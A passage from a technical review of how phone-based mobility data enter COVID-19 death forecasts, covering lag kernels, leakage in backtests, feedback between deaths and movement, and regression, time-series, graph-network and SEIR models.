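The curve may be too narrow. The middle half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 days spans about 8 days. In the CDC figures for people aged 65 and over, the middle half of deaths spans 16 days, even though those figures count only the time from first symptoms to death. The curve also ends at the date of death, so a forecaster who predicts deaths by date of report has to use a longer delay.

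Woody and colleagues used a second set of weights, a plain average of the previous seven days. They applied both sets to measures of time at home, full-time work away from home, and visits to places such as restaurants and parks. They kept the first three principal components of the series weighted with the 23.5-day kernel and the first component of the 7-day averages, so four numbers described movement in each state on each day.

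Woody and colleagues found that adding movement from the past week improved their forecasts, although movement that recent can have caused few of today's deaths. They explain that it lets the model respond to changes in distancing over the past month as well as to its level. Another possible reason is that people move less when they hear that an outbreak is getting worse, in which case recent movement data contain information about infections.

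### How much is still unknown on the forecast date

The predictor for a future day includes movement that has not happened yet. A forecast of deaths 14 days ahead lacks data on movement less than 14 days before the target day, which carries about 6% of the bell curve's weight. The missing share rises to 34% at 21 days ahead and 77% at 28 days.

Delays in the data add to this. At a 14-day horizon, 14% of the weight is unknown with the 3-day delay of SafeGraph's daily metrics. With a 7-day delay, 34% is unknown, the same as at a 21-day horizon with no delay.

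| Horizon | No delay | 3-day delay | 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |
| 14 days | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 21 days | 34% | 53% | 77% |
| 28 days | 77% | 89% | 97% |

These shares depend on the kernel. With a standard deviation of 12 days instead of 6, about a fifth of the weight would be unknown at 14 days even without a delay. If deaths take another week to be reported, the kernel's center moves back to 30.5 days and the unknown share at 28 days falls from 77% to 34%. With Woody and colleagues' 7-day average, all of the weight is unknown for a target more than a week ahead.

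A four-week forecast that uses this kernel depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about future movement. The simplest assumption is that movement won't change, and Woody and colleagues held each state's behavior at its average over the latest seven days of data. If movement instead rose by 10 percentage points right after the forecast date and stayed there, their predictor would be 0.6 points too low at 14 days and 7.7 points too low at 28 days. With the coefficient of 0.01 from the regression example at the beginning, the death forecast would be less than 1% too low at 14 days but about 7% too low at 28. Forecasters should also avoid holding movement at its level in a holiday week, since people soon return to their routines.

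Forecasters can also predict movement itself. Wilson found that when mobility in a county changed unexpectedly, the change faded over 30 to 40 days. A forecaster could therefore assume that movement will gradually return to its usual level. Using a single path, whether predicted or constant, makes the death forecast look too certain. It is better to simulate many paths, forecast deaths for each, and take the prediction interval from all the results.

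Scenarios suit longer horizons, where governments' decisions matter most. The forecaster might calculate deaths with movement unchanged, 10% higher and 20% lower. Each result depends on its assumption, so even a sound model can give the wrong number of deaths if people move more or less than assumed. Such assumptions are sometimes hard for outsiders to see. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* records for each of its 26 models whether the team assumed that social distancing would change during the forecast period.

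Forecasters can also avoid the question by fitting a separate model for each horizon that uses only movement up to the forecast date. Wilson did this for infections and Vahedi and colleagues for cases. McDonald and colleagues took the same approach with indicators other than mobility. The coefficients then reflect what people typically did next during the training period. The approach is convenient and prevents forecasters from using future data by mistake. It works less well if people begin to behave differently, and forecasters cannot use it to estimate the effects of a planned lockdown.

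### Testing with the data available at the time

To test a model on past dates, a researcher repeats its forecasts as if each date were today. The easiest mistake is to fill the kernel with movement recorded after the forecast date. In a test of a 28-day forecast from March 10, 2020, for example, 77% of the predictor would come from movement after that date, including during the first lockdowns. The model would appear to predict a change that nobody could have measured yet. Statisticians call this leakage. Such a test can still show how accurate the model would be if future movement were known, but it does not measure forecasting accuracy.

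Leakage also happens in less obvious ways. A centered average uses data from later days, and principal components or a scale calculated from the whole pandemic include information from its end. A forecaster who trains on Monday's data as though they arrived on Monday, when they arrived on Thursday, gives the model three days of data it would not have had in real time.

Even data for the right dates can leak future information into a forecast test if they include later revisions. McDonald and colleagues measured this effect in forecasts of COVID-19 cases in 2020, using indicators from medical claims, surveys and Google searches but not mobility. They compared models that used the data available on each date with models that used the final versions. The final data made the results look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the models. Two indicators from medical claims performed about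 equally with final data, but one did better with the data available at the time because its early values needed less revision.

That study made one exception, for Google's search data, which arrived at least a week late in 2020. The researchers used them with no delay, arguing that the delay was avoidable. The search indicator was also the only one that improved forecasts on average when cases were rising. Some of that advantage may come from ignoring the delay.

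Some researchers deliberately use final data. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, which forecasts hospital admissions, does so to compare models under ideal conditions. Results obtained this way show the most an indicator could contribute, which is probably more than it would contribute to a forecast made in real time.

For an honest test, the forecaster needs to know what each dataset looked like on each date. Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, describe how Delphi stores this information. Every value has two dates, one for the day it describes and one for the day Delphi issued it. When a value changes, Delphi adds a new record and keeps the old one. A hypothetical mobility index might look like this:

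| Day described | Day issued | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | July 4 | −20% |
| July 1 | July 11 | −24% |
| July 1 | November 3 | −23% |

To repeat a forecast from July 10, the researcher uses the latest value for July 1 issued by that day, −20%. A forecast from July 3 would have no value for July 1. Reinhart and colleagues recommend training models on early versions of the data too, so that the models learn from data as incomplete as those they will receive. A forecaster who keeps a private archive can use the same scheme and add the number of tracked phones and the provider's software version to each record.

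In Delphi's archive, the summaries of SafeGraph's daily mobility metrics changed only once after June 2020, and the weekly summaries never changed. For these series, delay is probably a bigger problem than revisions. The oldest archived versions date from June 20, 2020, for the daily data and November 30, 2020, for the weekly data, so researchers cannot use the archive to reconstruct what forecasters had during the first wave.

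Case and death counts are revised more, and importation pressure includes the cases of every origin. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike in reported cases in October 2020 disappeared on October 19, when a major correction also changed earlier figures. Errors in death counts can be much larger. Delphi's *COVIDcast Signal Changelog* records that on October 10, 2020, the data provider USAFacts put case counts in its deaths file, which made deaths appear 100 times higher. Delphi noticed the error the next day and repaired it on October 12. It then deleted the faulty version, so a test with this archive will not include the file that a forecaster might have downloaded at the time.

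### When deaths change movement

Deaths and cases also affect movement, so mobility is not strictly exogenous. Kwon and Koylu looked for effects in both directions in daily data for 425 US counties, over three waves between April 2020 and January 2021. They used Granger causality tests, which show whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past values provide. Overall, cases had more predictive influence on movement than movement had on cases. The tests cannot establish causes, and they covered cases, not deaths.

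A hypothetical example shows why this matters for only some uses of a model. Suppose that cutting movement by 10 percentage points lowers deaths four weeks later by 10%, and that people make this cut on their own when they hear of an outbreak that would otherwise raise deaths by 15%. Deaths then change by a factor of 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035, so in the data a fall in movement is followed by a 3.5% rise in deaths.

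For a forecast, 3.5% is the right answer. A forecaster who sees people staying home can conclude that an outbreak is under way and that deaths will rise slightly, as long as people keep reacting in the same way. But the same model would predict that a government order to stay home would increase deaths by 3.5%, when it would actually reduce them by 10%.

Wilson tried to isolate changes in mobility that infections had not caused. The study used data from more than 2,000 US counties and estimated a separate equation for each horizon h, counted in 10-day periods:

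log I(t+h) − log I(t) = ψ · log M(t) + controls + county effect + period effect + error

I is the number of new infections, which Wilson measured with reported cases, and M is mobility. The controls include the latest growth in cases, so the model compares counties whose outbreaks were growing equally fast. They also include three earlier values of mobility, temperature, rainfall and the share of people already infected. The county effect removes lasting differences such as population density, and the period effect removes anything that affected the whole country at once, such as national news. The coefficient ψ measures what followed when mobility in a county rose more than these factors would predict.

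With the Dallas Fed's index, 10% more mobility led to about 6% more infections 30 days later and about 9% more after 60 days. Wilson repeated the analysis with deaths, using them to estimate infections 21 days earlier. The results were similar but less precise.

The controls can only remove reactions to things the model includes. People may stay home because a local hospital is full or a neighbor is ill, before the case counts show it. They may also start wearing masks in the same week they start staying home. The main equation leaves out masks, so its mobility estimate would include their effect. The estimates are probably closer to the true effect than a simple regression's, but it is hard to tell how close.

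For forecasting, Wilson had to remove the period effects, because nobody can estimate the effect of a future period. Wilson notes that a forecast needs predictive power, not a causal interpretation. The table shows the percentage change in infections 30 days later for each 1% increase in mobility, with and without period effects.

| Measure of mobility | With period effects | Without period effects |
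|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed index | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Workplaces | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Retail and restaurants | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Transit stations | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Parks | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The coefficient for grocery shops and pharmacies is about 50% larger in the forecasting version. Much of the difference may come from national waves that affected both shopping and infections. The larger coefficient can help a forecast, but it would mislead an official deciding whether to limit the number of shoppers.

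Wilson's national forecasts were accurate at short horizons. On January 10, 2021, the model predicted that infections would fall by 63% in 30 days, and they fell by 62%. A 60-day forecast from an earlier date predicted a fall of 36%, but infections fell by 64%. Forecasts for individual counties were much less accurate, with a typical 30-day error of a factor of about 1.6. These results are limited evidence that feedback does little harm, because each horizon had only one test date and infections fell over all of the test periods.

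Wilson also used the forecasting model to explain the decline by replacing each input with its county average. Using average mobility made the predicted decline slightly slower, whereas replacing the growing number of people already infected with its average made predicted infections continue to rise at first. This hypothetical calculation uses the version of the model without period effects, which makes it easier to confuse cause and reaction.

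Feedback can also make an ordinary forecast less accurate if the horizon is long. A forecast that holds movement constant will tend to be too high when deaths are rising, because it leaves out people's growing caution, and too low when deaths are falling. One remedy is to forecast deaths and movement together, so that each day's predicted deaths affect the next day's predicted movement.

To answer "what if" questions, researchers need changes in movement that have nothing to do with the epidemic. Bad weather is one source because it keeps people at home regardless of the death toll. Temperature is a poor choice because Wilson found that cold weather was followed by more infections even when mobility was the same. Rain is more promising because it had no significant effect of its own. But rain also moves gatherings indoors, where the virus spreads more easily, and phone data may not show that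 shift.

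## Using the predictor in statistical and neural network forecasts of deaths

A forecaster can add a suitably lagged mobility series to a model in several ways. In a regression, mobility can change the shape of the curve that describes daily deaths. In a time series model, it is another predictor alongside past deaths. In a graph neural network, the flows between places determine which places' data the model combines.

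### A regression in which movement shapes the death curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for every US state on March 26, 2020. The forecasts drew wide attention after a White House briefing cited them. IHME assumed that daily deaths in each state would rise and fall roughly along a bell curve, and that distancing would limit the rise. It estimated this effect from the dates of stay-at-home orders and the death curves of Chinese and European cities that had taken similar measures.

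Woody and colleagues kept the bell curve but let SafeGraph's phone data determine its shape. Their model for daily deaths has three parts:

y(i, t) ~ NegBin(λ(i, t), r)

log λ(i, t) = log N(i) + β₀(i, t) + β₁(i, t) · t + β₂(i, t) · t²

(β₀, β₁, β₂) = μ + Γ · x(i, t) + η(i)

Here y(i, t) is the number of deaths in state i on day t, λ is the expected number and N is the state's population. Day 0 is the day when deaths in the state reached 3 per 10 million residents. The vector x contains the four numbers that describe movement in the state, described in the previous section. Γ is a table of 12 coefficients that turn those four numbers into changes in the three β values. μ is an average across states, and η is each state's deviation from it. Another term allows for weekends, when authorities report fewer deaths.

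If β₂ is negative, the second equation describes a bell curve that peaks on day −β₁ / (2β₂). For example, with β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = −0.005, deaths peak on day 20 at about 7.4 times their day 0 level. If staying home more lowers β₁ to 0.15, deaths peak on day 15 at about 3.1 times their day 0 level, which is a 58% lower peak. Because x changes every day, the curve does too, and the fitted path need not look like a single bell.

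The negative binomial distribution in the first equation allows daily counts to vary more than the simpler Poisson distribution does. If the model expects 50 deaths and r is 10, the standard deviation is about 17 deaths, compared with 7 for the Poisson. The state deviations η help where there is little data, because a state with few deaths gets a curve close to the average, while a state with many deaths can depart from it.

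The model does not describe how infection spreads. Woody and colleagues therefore warned that it could not project what would happen after the first wave, and they limited its forecasts to two or three weeks.

### The comparison with IHME

Woody and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data up to April 3, 2020, and forecasting the next 13 days. The average error across US states was 13.2 deaths per day, 42% lower than the 22.8 for the forecasts IHME had published on April 3. The 95% intervals contained 98.4% of the daily counts, so they were slightly too wide.

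IHME's intervals, by contrast, were too narrow. Woody and colleagues cite another group's finding that only 27% of the next day's counts fell within the 95% intervals of IHME's April 1 forecasts. They blame the way IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths. If a state has 1,000 deaths by Monday and 1,050 by Tuesday, both totals include the first 1,000, so a model that is too high on Monday will probably be too high on Tuesday. IHME's method treated the two errors as independent, which made the forecasts look far more certain than they were. Woody and colleagues fitted daily deaths instead, which would have improved the intervals even without phone data.

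The two models also used different training data. IHME drew on epidemics abroad, while Woody and colleagues used only US deaths. The lower average error could therefore come from the phone data, the training data or the error model. The foreign data may have mattered less, because the fit hardly changed when Woody and colleagues added information from European death rates to their own model. But they added it in a different way from IHME, so this is only weak evidence.

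To isolate the contribution of the phone data, they could have run their model with the dates of stay-at-home orders in place of x, or without x. They report neither test. They did find that movement in the past week improved the forecasts, but both versions of the phone data they compared included the older movement.

The timing of the test also favored mobility data. People who died between April 4 and 16 typically caught the virus 23.5 days earlier, around March 11 to 24, when movement was falling quickly across the country. At a 13-day horizon, only about 4% of the kernel's weight fell on days after the forecast date. The phone data also showed changes in movement that the dates of state orders did not reflect. In Texas, many large cities told people to stay home before the state did, and movement there fell days before the statewide order. A single test in the first wave does not show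 whether the model would have done as well later, when movement changed less. Since the error is measured in deaths, it also depends heavily on New York, which had by far the most deaths in early April.

### Adding an outside predictor to a seasonal time series model

A more general approach is to start with a model that predicts deaths from their own past and add other variables. Toutiaee and colleagues at the University of Georgia did this with a SARIMAX model. The first part of the name stands for "seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average", and the X stands for the outside predictors. Toutiaee, Sivaraja and colleagues (2021), in *Improving COVID-19 Forecasting using eXogenous Variables*, forecast daily US deaths up to 14 days ahead. Their equation is:

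φ(B) Φ(B⁷) ∇ ∇₇ log D(t) = θ(B) Θ(B⁷) ε(t) + Σ βᵢ · xᵢ(t)

D(t) is the number of deaths reported on day t. The symbol ∇₇ subtracts the value for the same weekday a week earlier, and ∇ subtracts the value for the previous day. If reported deaths are 8% higher this Sunday than last Sunday and 10% higher this Monday than last Monday, the weekly increases in logarithms are 0.077 and 0.095, and the model uses their difference, 0.018. Comparing the same weekdays removes most of the weekly reporting pattern.

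B means "one day earlier" and B⁷ "one week earlier". φ and Φ are sets of weights on past values of the series, and θ and Θ are sets of weights on past forecast errors, ε. Toutiaee and colleagues used 12 such weights. The outside predictors, xᵢ, were the numbers of COVID-19 patients in hospital and in intensive care.

When a forecaster uses a mobility index as x, the result depends on where x enters the equation. The table shows three options in a simplified weekly model with a coefficient of 0.01. In each case, movement rises by 10 percentage points and stays there.

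| What movement affects | Deaths after 1 week | Deaths after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The number of deaths | +11% | +11% |
| The weekly growth of deaths | +11% | +49% |
| The change in weekly growth | +11% | +172% |

The second row is the most plausible for an epidemic, because infections multiply faster for as long as people have more contact. It matches the plain regression at the beginning, with b = 1. Toutiaee and colleagues' equation matches the last row, because it takes differences of the deaths but not of x. A forecaster who put a mobility index into that equation unchanged would assume that growth keeps accelerating as long as people move more than usual. Using the weekly change in the index instead would come closer to the second row.

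Software packages may also use similar names for different models. *Dynamic regression*, a teaching page from Utrecht University, explains that a model with outside inputs and a regression with autocorrelated errors look alike but can describe quite different patterns over time. In the first, past values of the outcome carry the effect of a change in an input forward. If the model keeps 80% of the previous day's value, a one-day effect of 10% is followed by effects of about 8% and 6%. In the second, the effect ends after that day. The same coefficient means different things in the two models, so a forecaster should check which one the software fits before comparing results.

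### Where the future values of a predictor come from

In Toutiaee and colleagues' equation, deaths on a given day depend on the number of patients in hospital that day. Forecasting deaths 14 days ahead therefore requires hospital numbers for 14 days ahead. As with future movement, the forecaster has to predict or assume these values, as the textbook chapter *Forecasting* explains. Another chapter, *Forecasting with regression*, calls the result an ex ante forecast, whereas an ex post forecast uses later information on the predictors.

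Toutiaee and colleagues do not say how they supplied the future hospital numbers, but their results for national deaths give some reason to suspect they used the actual numbers. The symmetric percentage error of the SARIMAX model rose only from 13.3% one day ahead to 15.2% at 14 days, while the error of the same kind of model without hospital data rose from 16.0% to 26.9%. Forecasts normally get worse as the horizon grows, unless the model already has information about the target day. However, hospital numbers change slowly, so even a simple forecast of them might have kept the error low.

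Two other models in the same study avoid the problem. One is a regression that predicts the weekly change in deaths separately for each horizon, using only data lagged by at least that horizon. It includes up to 14 days of past deaths and hospital data, and an MCP penalty sets the less useful coefficients to zero. The other is a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts deaths and hospital numbers together from their past values and so makes its own hospital forecasts. Both methods would also work with mobility data.

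*Spatio-temporal prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic in US counties* proposes a single neural network that predicts cases, deaths and mobility for all counties at once. Forecasters then don't have to assume how movement will change, but errors in the predicted movement can affect the predicted deaths.

### Graph neural networks: places as nodes, flows as links

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. In epidemic forecasting, the nodes are usually places and the links represent travel. *Predicting COVID-19 positivity and hospitalization with multi-scale graph neural networks* explains how a graph neural network works, though it forecasts the share of positive tests and hospitalizations instead of deaths. Each region starts with a list of numbers that describes its outbreak. In every layer of the network, the region receives "messages" from the regions linked to it.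 Each message combines the state of the outbreak in the other region with the number of people who arrived from there. The network uses these messages to update the region's numbers.

As a simplified example of what happens over several layers, suppose state A has 100 deaths, B has 20 and C has 10, with links between A and B and between B and C. In each layer, every state takes the average of its own value and those of its neighbors.

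| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| After one layer | 60 | 43.3 | 15 |
| After two layers | 51.7 | 39.4 | 29.2 |

After one layer, C's value reflects only its own deaths and B's. After two, it also reflects the large outbreak in A, although A and C have no direct link. A real network multiplies the values by weights that it learns from past data, so the results are intermediate numbers and not forecasts.

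The formula for importation pressure in the previous section amounts to one such layer with fixed weights. Forecasters can use flows without a neural network by putting importation pressure into an ordinary regression. A graph network is more flexible because it can learn how much each layer matters, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same short history.

Toutiaee and colleagues built a graph network to forecast deaths by state, using population flows between states from the Wisconsin dataset described earlier, for January 19, 2020, to January 19, 2021. Two graph layers combined the states' deaths, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), designed for sequences, then processed the results. The model used the previous 10 days of data.

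To make the graph, they averaged each flow over time, then set the link to 1 if the flow was among the largest 20% and to 0 otherwise. With 50 states, that keeps about 500 of 2,500 possible links. This removes most of the information in the flows. A route with 100,000 travelers a day gets the same weight as one just above the cutoff. If the cutoff applied to all routes together, small states such as Wyoming may have had very few links. Most importantly, the graph was the same during the April lockdown as in the weeks before Christmas, so it contained no information about changes in movement.

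Toutiaee and colleagues then adjusted the table with the Gram–Schmidt process, which makes a table's columns mathematically independent. This may have distorted even the remaining pattern, because the process generally replaces zeros and ones with fractions, some of them negative. They do not show the resulting table, so it is unclear how closely the final links matched travel.

The average may also have included the test period, which was the last 112 days of the year covered by both the flow data and the state death data. Toutiaee and colleagues do not say whether they left those days out. If they included them, the test involved leakage, but the effect was probably small because the busiest routes between states change little over a year. Any leakage would also have favored the graph network, which still performed poorly.

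Another weakness is that deaths are the only information used about each state. People who die today caught the virus more than three weeks ago. If some of them traveled to another state soon after infection and infected people there, any resulting deaths will typically come about a week after their own. A neighboring state's deaths therefore give little advance warning, and its recent cases would give more.

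Other researchers have kept more of the flow information, but mostly to forecast cases. Fritz, Dorigatti and Rügamer (2022), in *Combining graph neural networks and spatio-temporal disease models*, describe an early system that builds a separate graph from Facebook data for each point in time. *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer* keeps the size and direction of each flow but uses average weekly mobility to predict the next day's cases.

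A graph that changes over time has the same problem as hospital data, because its links for future days are unknown. *EpiLLM* (2025) compares several solutions in forecasts of disease spread, not specifically deaths. One version averages recent flows, another reuses the latest ones, and the full model predicts flows and disease together. It concludes that predicting both is essential for forecasting several steps ahead. By contrast, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant gain from mobility data or graph layers in forecasts of cases.

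DeepGLEAM, which took part in the US Forecast Hub, was probably the best-documented graph model in regular use for forecasting deaths. Its links represent commuting and air travel, not phone flows. In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, its relative WIS was 0.83, compared with 1 for the baseline. The hub had no version without the graph, so this result does not show how much the links contributed.

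### What the Georgia comparison shows

Toutiaee and colleagues tested their models on two sets of daily deaths. The national series ran from February 26, 2020, to March 7, 2021, and they used the first 236 days for training and the last 140 for testing. The state series ran from March 29, 2020, to January 19, 2021, with 185 days for training and 112 for testing. Both test periods included the large wave of the first winter. The table gives the symmetric percentage error averaged over horizons from 1 to 14 days. They added up the state forecasts and compared the total with national deaths.

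| Model | Outside information | National data | State data, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (repeats the latest day) | None | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| SARIMA | None | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| SARIMAX | Patients in hospital and intensive care | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| VAR | Hospital, intensive care and ventilator numbers | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| MCP regression | Hospital data | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Graph network with LSTM | Links based on phone flows | 35.5% | 36.7% |

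The study mainly claims that the best models had 59% less error than the graph network on national data and about 52% less on state data. These figures are large mainly because the graph network was so inaccurate. SARIMA, which uses no outside information, is a better baseline for judging the value of hospital data. SARIMAX had 35% less error than SARIMA on national data, but that result is uncertain because of the question about future hospital numbers. VAR and the MCP regression, which do not have this problem, had 20% and 10% less error than SARIMA on national data, and 12% and 16% less on state data. These estimates are more credible, although the models also differ in other ways.

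The benefit was less consistent in individual states. Toutiaee and colleagues give results for six of them, and in Georgia SARIMA was more accurate than all three models with hospital data. Errors in single states were also much larger, often 30% to 60%, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when state forecasts are added up.

The random walk, which repeats the last observed value, is an unusually weak baseline for daily deaths. At most horizons it forecasts one weekday with the value from another, so the weekly reporting cycle adds to its error. At horizons of 7 and 14 days the weekdays match, and the error drops sharply.

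| State data, added up | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| SARIMAX | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| MCP regression | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Graph network with LSTM | 35.7% | 44.5% |

Repeating last week's figures would have matched SARIMAX and had about half the error of the graph network. Two weeks ahead, the MCP regression and VAR (20.1% error) were both clearly better. The results are also based on few forecasts. Toutiaee and colleagues moved the forecast date forward two weeks at a time, which would give about 10 forecasts per horizon for the national data and 8 for the states.

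These results do not show whether phone flows help to forecast deaths. The best-performing models did not use flows, and Toutiaee and colleagues did not run the graph network without them. They could have done so with an LSTM alone or a graph that links each state only to itself. They also did not add a mobility index to SARIMAX or the MCP regression, which would have been a fairer test of movement as a predictor.

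The graph network may have failed for reasons unrelated to mobility. Its LSTM layer had between 150 and 300 units. Even with 150, the connections within that layer alone would have about 90,000 weights, and the model had only 185 days of state data to learn them from. SARIMAX had 12 weights for past values and errors. The forecast horizon was also too short for movement to matter much. Many people who die within two weeks are already in hospital on the forecast date, which helps to explain why hospital data were useful.

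### Operational models with many signals

Other teams put mobility into models that also use many other kinds of data and learn how much weight to give it. *DeepCOVID*, by Rodríguez, Tabassum and colleagues, describes a neural network from the Georgia Institute of Technology whose forecasts were submitted to the US hub from April 2020. The network predicts weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead and daily hospitalizations up to 28 days ahead, for the US and for each state. Its 24 signals include cases, hospital data, tests, surveys, readings from digital thermometers and seven measures of mobility, six of which match the categories in Google's index.

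When the team began, it had only about one month of data with any deaths, so it used a very small network, with three layers of 10, 5 and 2 units. With all 24 signals and one past value of the target as inputs, the network has about 330 weights, which is still many for a few months of weekly data. To make the forecast depend less on chance, the team trained 80 networks, each on a different random sample of the data, and used the spread of their predictions for the prediction interval. The predictions for each forecast week are added to the training data for the next, which keeps the weekly forecasts consistent.

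DeepCOVID has a separate model for each forecast horizon, but each uses only the latest value of each signal. This week's movement therefore has about the right lead time for predicting deaths four weeks ahead, but it is too recent to predict next week's deaths unless movement has been stable for several weeks.

Rodríguez and colleagues measured the value of each group of signals by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the errors. The table shows the results for deaths one to four weeks ahead, from June 8 to September 7, 2020. The numbers are t-statistics, which measure how clearly the error changed. Positive values mean the signals helped, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

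| Signals removed | US | California | Georgia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 10.0 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Testing | 6.1 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Cases, hospital and emergency data | 3.5 | 6.1 | 1.3 | −14.2 |
| Exposure (contact between phones) | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Mobility had the highest value in all four places. This is better evidence than the Woody or Toutiaee comparisons because the model was the same in every other respect and the target was deaths. But a t-statistic does not measure how much the error fell, and a tiny improvement can have a high t-statistic if it is consistent across the 80 networks. Those networks learned from overlapping data and forecast the same few weeks, so the test is weak evidence of whether mobility would help in another season. The exposure signals also come from phones, so removing mobility did not remove all information about movement. The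 large negative value for Texas suggests that some results reflect data quality at the time.

The team also used this method to explain forecasts before the outcomes were known. DeepCOVID predicted the second US peak in deaths three weeks in advance, based mainly on mobility. The team was unsure whether movement still reflected social distancing by July, but it trusted the forecast more because testing data also indicated that peak.

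Over those three months, DeepCOVID's national forecasts one and two weeks ahead were more accurate than those of the hub's ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate in the hub's longer evaluation, which covers state forecasts up to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. Cramer and colleagues report a relative WIS of 0.75 for DeepCOVID and 0.61 for the ensemble. DeepCOVID's 95% intervals contained 84% of the outcomes.

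MIT-LCP, another model from the US hub, used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining error. A tree might split counties by whether they had more than 500 cases three weeks ago and then by whether their poverty rate is above 15%. The model predicted weekly deaths in each county one to four weeks ahead and added them up for states and the country. Its inputs were cases, deaths, tests, hospital data, county characteristics and exposure indices from the location data company PlaceIQ. The team trained the model once, then retrained it on the most useful inputs.

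The most important inputs were cases and deaths from two and three weeks earlier, followed by the share of people without a high school diploma, poverty and the number of hospitals. The team did not list the phone data among the most influential inputs. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the median error of MIT-LCP's national forecasts was about 15%. Four of the six models in the comparison that simulated transmission had a larger median error. One of the other two, from the University of Massachusetts, was the only model that consistently did better than MIT-LCP in state forecasts. The team did not publish a version without the phone data, so the results do not show whether the data helped.

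*Predictive value of cellphone geolocated mobility, vaccination, and social factors* (Johnson, 2023) used gradient boosting to predict COVID-19 deaths in Georgia's 159 counties from March 2020 to March 2022. The model included SafeGraph visits to schools, restaurants, grocery stores and public transport, as well as vaccination, age, political affiliation and other factors. It explained about 60% of the variation in deaths. Johnson tried three ways of measuring movement and found little difference between them. That could mean that all three worked equally well, or that the other factors accounted for most of the model's predictive power.

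The hub's results suggest that extra data alone did not make a model accurate. Cramer and colleagues found that four of the seven best individual models used data other than cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and three did not.

### Limiting the influence of noisy mobility data

A large model trained on little data can learn patterns from errors in the mobility data. One response is to give mobility a small role at first and let the model increase it only if that improves the forecast. *MiCA* (Guo, Deng and Shen, 2026) presents an add-on that does this for existing forecasting models, and tests it on daily COVID-19 cases and deaths in 49 US states, weekly influenza in the same states, and weekly dengue fever in 27 Brazilian municipalities.

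MiCA uses one mobility series per state instead of origin-destination flows. It applies a method called PCMCI to find pairs of states in which changes in one state's movement tend to precede changes in the other's. PCMCI tests each possible link while controlling for other states and earlier values, and MiCA records only the statistically significant links in a table S. A link does not mean that people travel between the two states, because it could also appear if one state usually lifted its restrictions a week before the other.

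The add-on then updates each state's numbers, Z, with information from the linked states:

new Z = normalized [Z + W · (λ · S · Z)]

W is a set of learned weights, and λ controls the overall influence of the links. The model calculates λ as ln(1 + e^θ), where θ is a learned number. Training starts with a negative θ, and a θ of −3, for example, gives a λ of about 0.05. A penalty on large values of λ discourages use of the links without a clear benefit. Guo, Deng and Shen also use a second set of gates, one for each link, which can shut out a doubtful link between two states and keep the others. They prove that λ and the size of the links limit how far the add-on can change a forecast, and it has no effect when λ = 0.

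The study added MiCA to two simple models, DLinear and RAM. DLinear is linear, and RAM is a version of a transformer (a common type of neural network) without attention layers. The table shows the mean absolute error of the COVID-19 death forecasts, averaged over horizons of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, on the study's scale.

| Model | Without MiCA | With MiCA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.326 | 0.858 | −35% |
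| RAM | 0.534 | 0.516 | −3% |

MiCA made a large difference to DLinear, the weaker model, and a small one to RAM. Choosing the better model mattered more than adding mobility data, since RAM without it had a much lower error than DLinear with it. RAM was also more accurate than two graph networks from traffic forecasting, which supports the idea that small models suit short epidemic series.

Some of the improvement may come from the extra weights, since MiCA more than tripled the size of RAM, from about 145,000 weights to 482,000. To test this, Guo, Deng and Shen replaced the mobility links with a table that links each state only to itself. The error rose by 2.0% for RAM and 7.7% for DLinear, so the links did contribute something. Using simple correlations between the mobility series instead of PCMCI raised the error by 1.9% and 5.7%. For RAM, the stronger model, correlations were hardly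 better than no links between states. It is unclear whether these figures are for deaths alone or for all four targets.

The study avoids one form of leakage by using only mobility data from before the end of the training period. The links stay fixed afterward, so the forecasts do not use current movement. If everyone stayed home in the week before the forecast date, MiCA's forecast would not change until the effect appeared in the death data. The improvement therefore comes from information about which states' epidemics resemble or follow one another, not from the weeks of warning that a fall in movement could give.

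The gates have a similar limit because they are set during training, when forecasts can be compared with known deaths. If movement and deaths later become less closely related, the gates stay the same until someone retrains the model.

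## Using the predictor in models of transmission

The regression by Woody and colleagues does not describe how people infect one another. Other researchers use models of the epidemic itself, in which mobility changes the rate of transmission. These models calculate infections day by day and derive deaths from them.

### From movement to infections to deaths

The most common model of this kind is the SEIR model, which divides a population into four groups. Susceptible people (S) can still catch the virus. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot pass it on yet. Infectious people (I) can, and removed people (R) have recovered, isolated themselves or died. Three daily flows connect the groups:

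new infections = β · I · S / N

people who become infectious = E / L

people removed = I / G

N is the population, L is the average number of days between infection and becoming infectious, and G is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible. The reproduction number is then β · G.

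Mobility enters through β. In the simplest version, β changes in proportion to movement, so halving movement halves transmission. Deaths then follow from past infections:

D(t) = IFR · Σ w(l) · new infections(t − l)

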